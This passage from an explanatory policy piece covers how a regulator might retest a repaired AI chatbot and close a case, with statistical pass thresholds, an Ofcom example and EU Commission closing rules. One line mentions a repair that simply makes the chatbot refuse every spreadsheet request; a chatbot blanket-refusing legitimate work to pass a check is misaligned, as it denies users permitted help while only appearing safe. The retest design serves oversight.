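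Any early restriction should have an end date. Otherwise an understaffed regulator can leave a restriction based on a false alarm in force for months, and the developer suffers for a backlog it didn't cause. If the regulator had to renew the restriction every few weeks, using its latest evidence, it would have a reason to finish the inspection.

### Retesting and closing the case

After a repair, the regulator needs new requests that test the same weakness, since the developer has already seen the original nine. If the old version gave harmful answers to 31 of 100 spreadsheet requests and the repaired one gives none to 100 new ones, the repaired version's failure rate on such requests is probably below 3%. They make up about a tenth of the hazardous requests, so they would then add at most 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

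The regulator should also draw a new general sample of 300, in case the repair has weakened something else. Using the seven-failure rule again would be too generous, because a chatbot that still fails on 3% of requests would have a 20% chance of passing with six failures or fewer. If the regulator closes the case only after four failures or fewer, that chance falls to about 5%. A chatbot that now fails at exactly the tolerated rate would pass 82% of the time, and one that fails on 0.5% of requests would pass about 98% of the time. Requiring a better result to close a case than to avoid one is reasonable because the regulator now has evidence that something was wrong.

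A set of harmless requests belongs in the retest as well, in case the developer's repair was to make the chatbot refuse every spreadsheet.

Regulators should be careful about closing a case just because one measurement has improved. X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. After the first one, Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removes such content, even though X's moderation had become faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A developer could likewise answer the regulator's alarms within an hour without fixing the filter.

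If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the provider's model, the Commission must hear that company before closing the case. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures turn out not to work, the decision relied on false or incomplete information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

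A regulator that can reopen a case can more easily close it promptly, which helps a developer that has done nothing wrong. The closing decision should state which version the regulator tested, which weakness it examined and why it stopped. A regulator that closes a false alarm should say clearly that it found no fault, particularly if it had named the developer. If it closes the case because the developer has made a repair, it should retest after the next major update, since the last one broke the filter.
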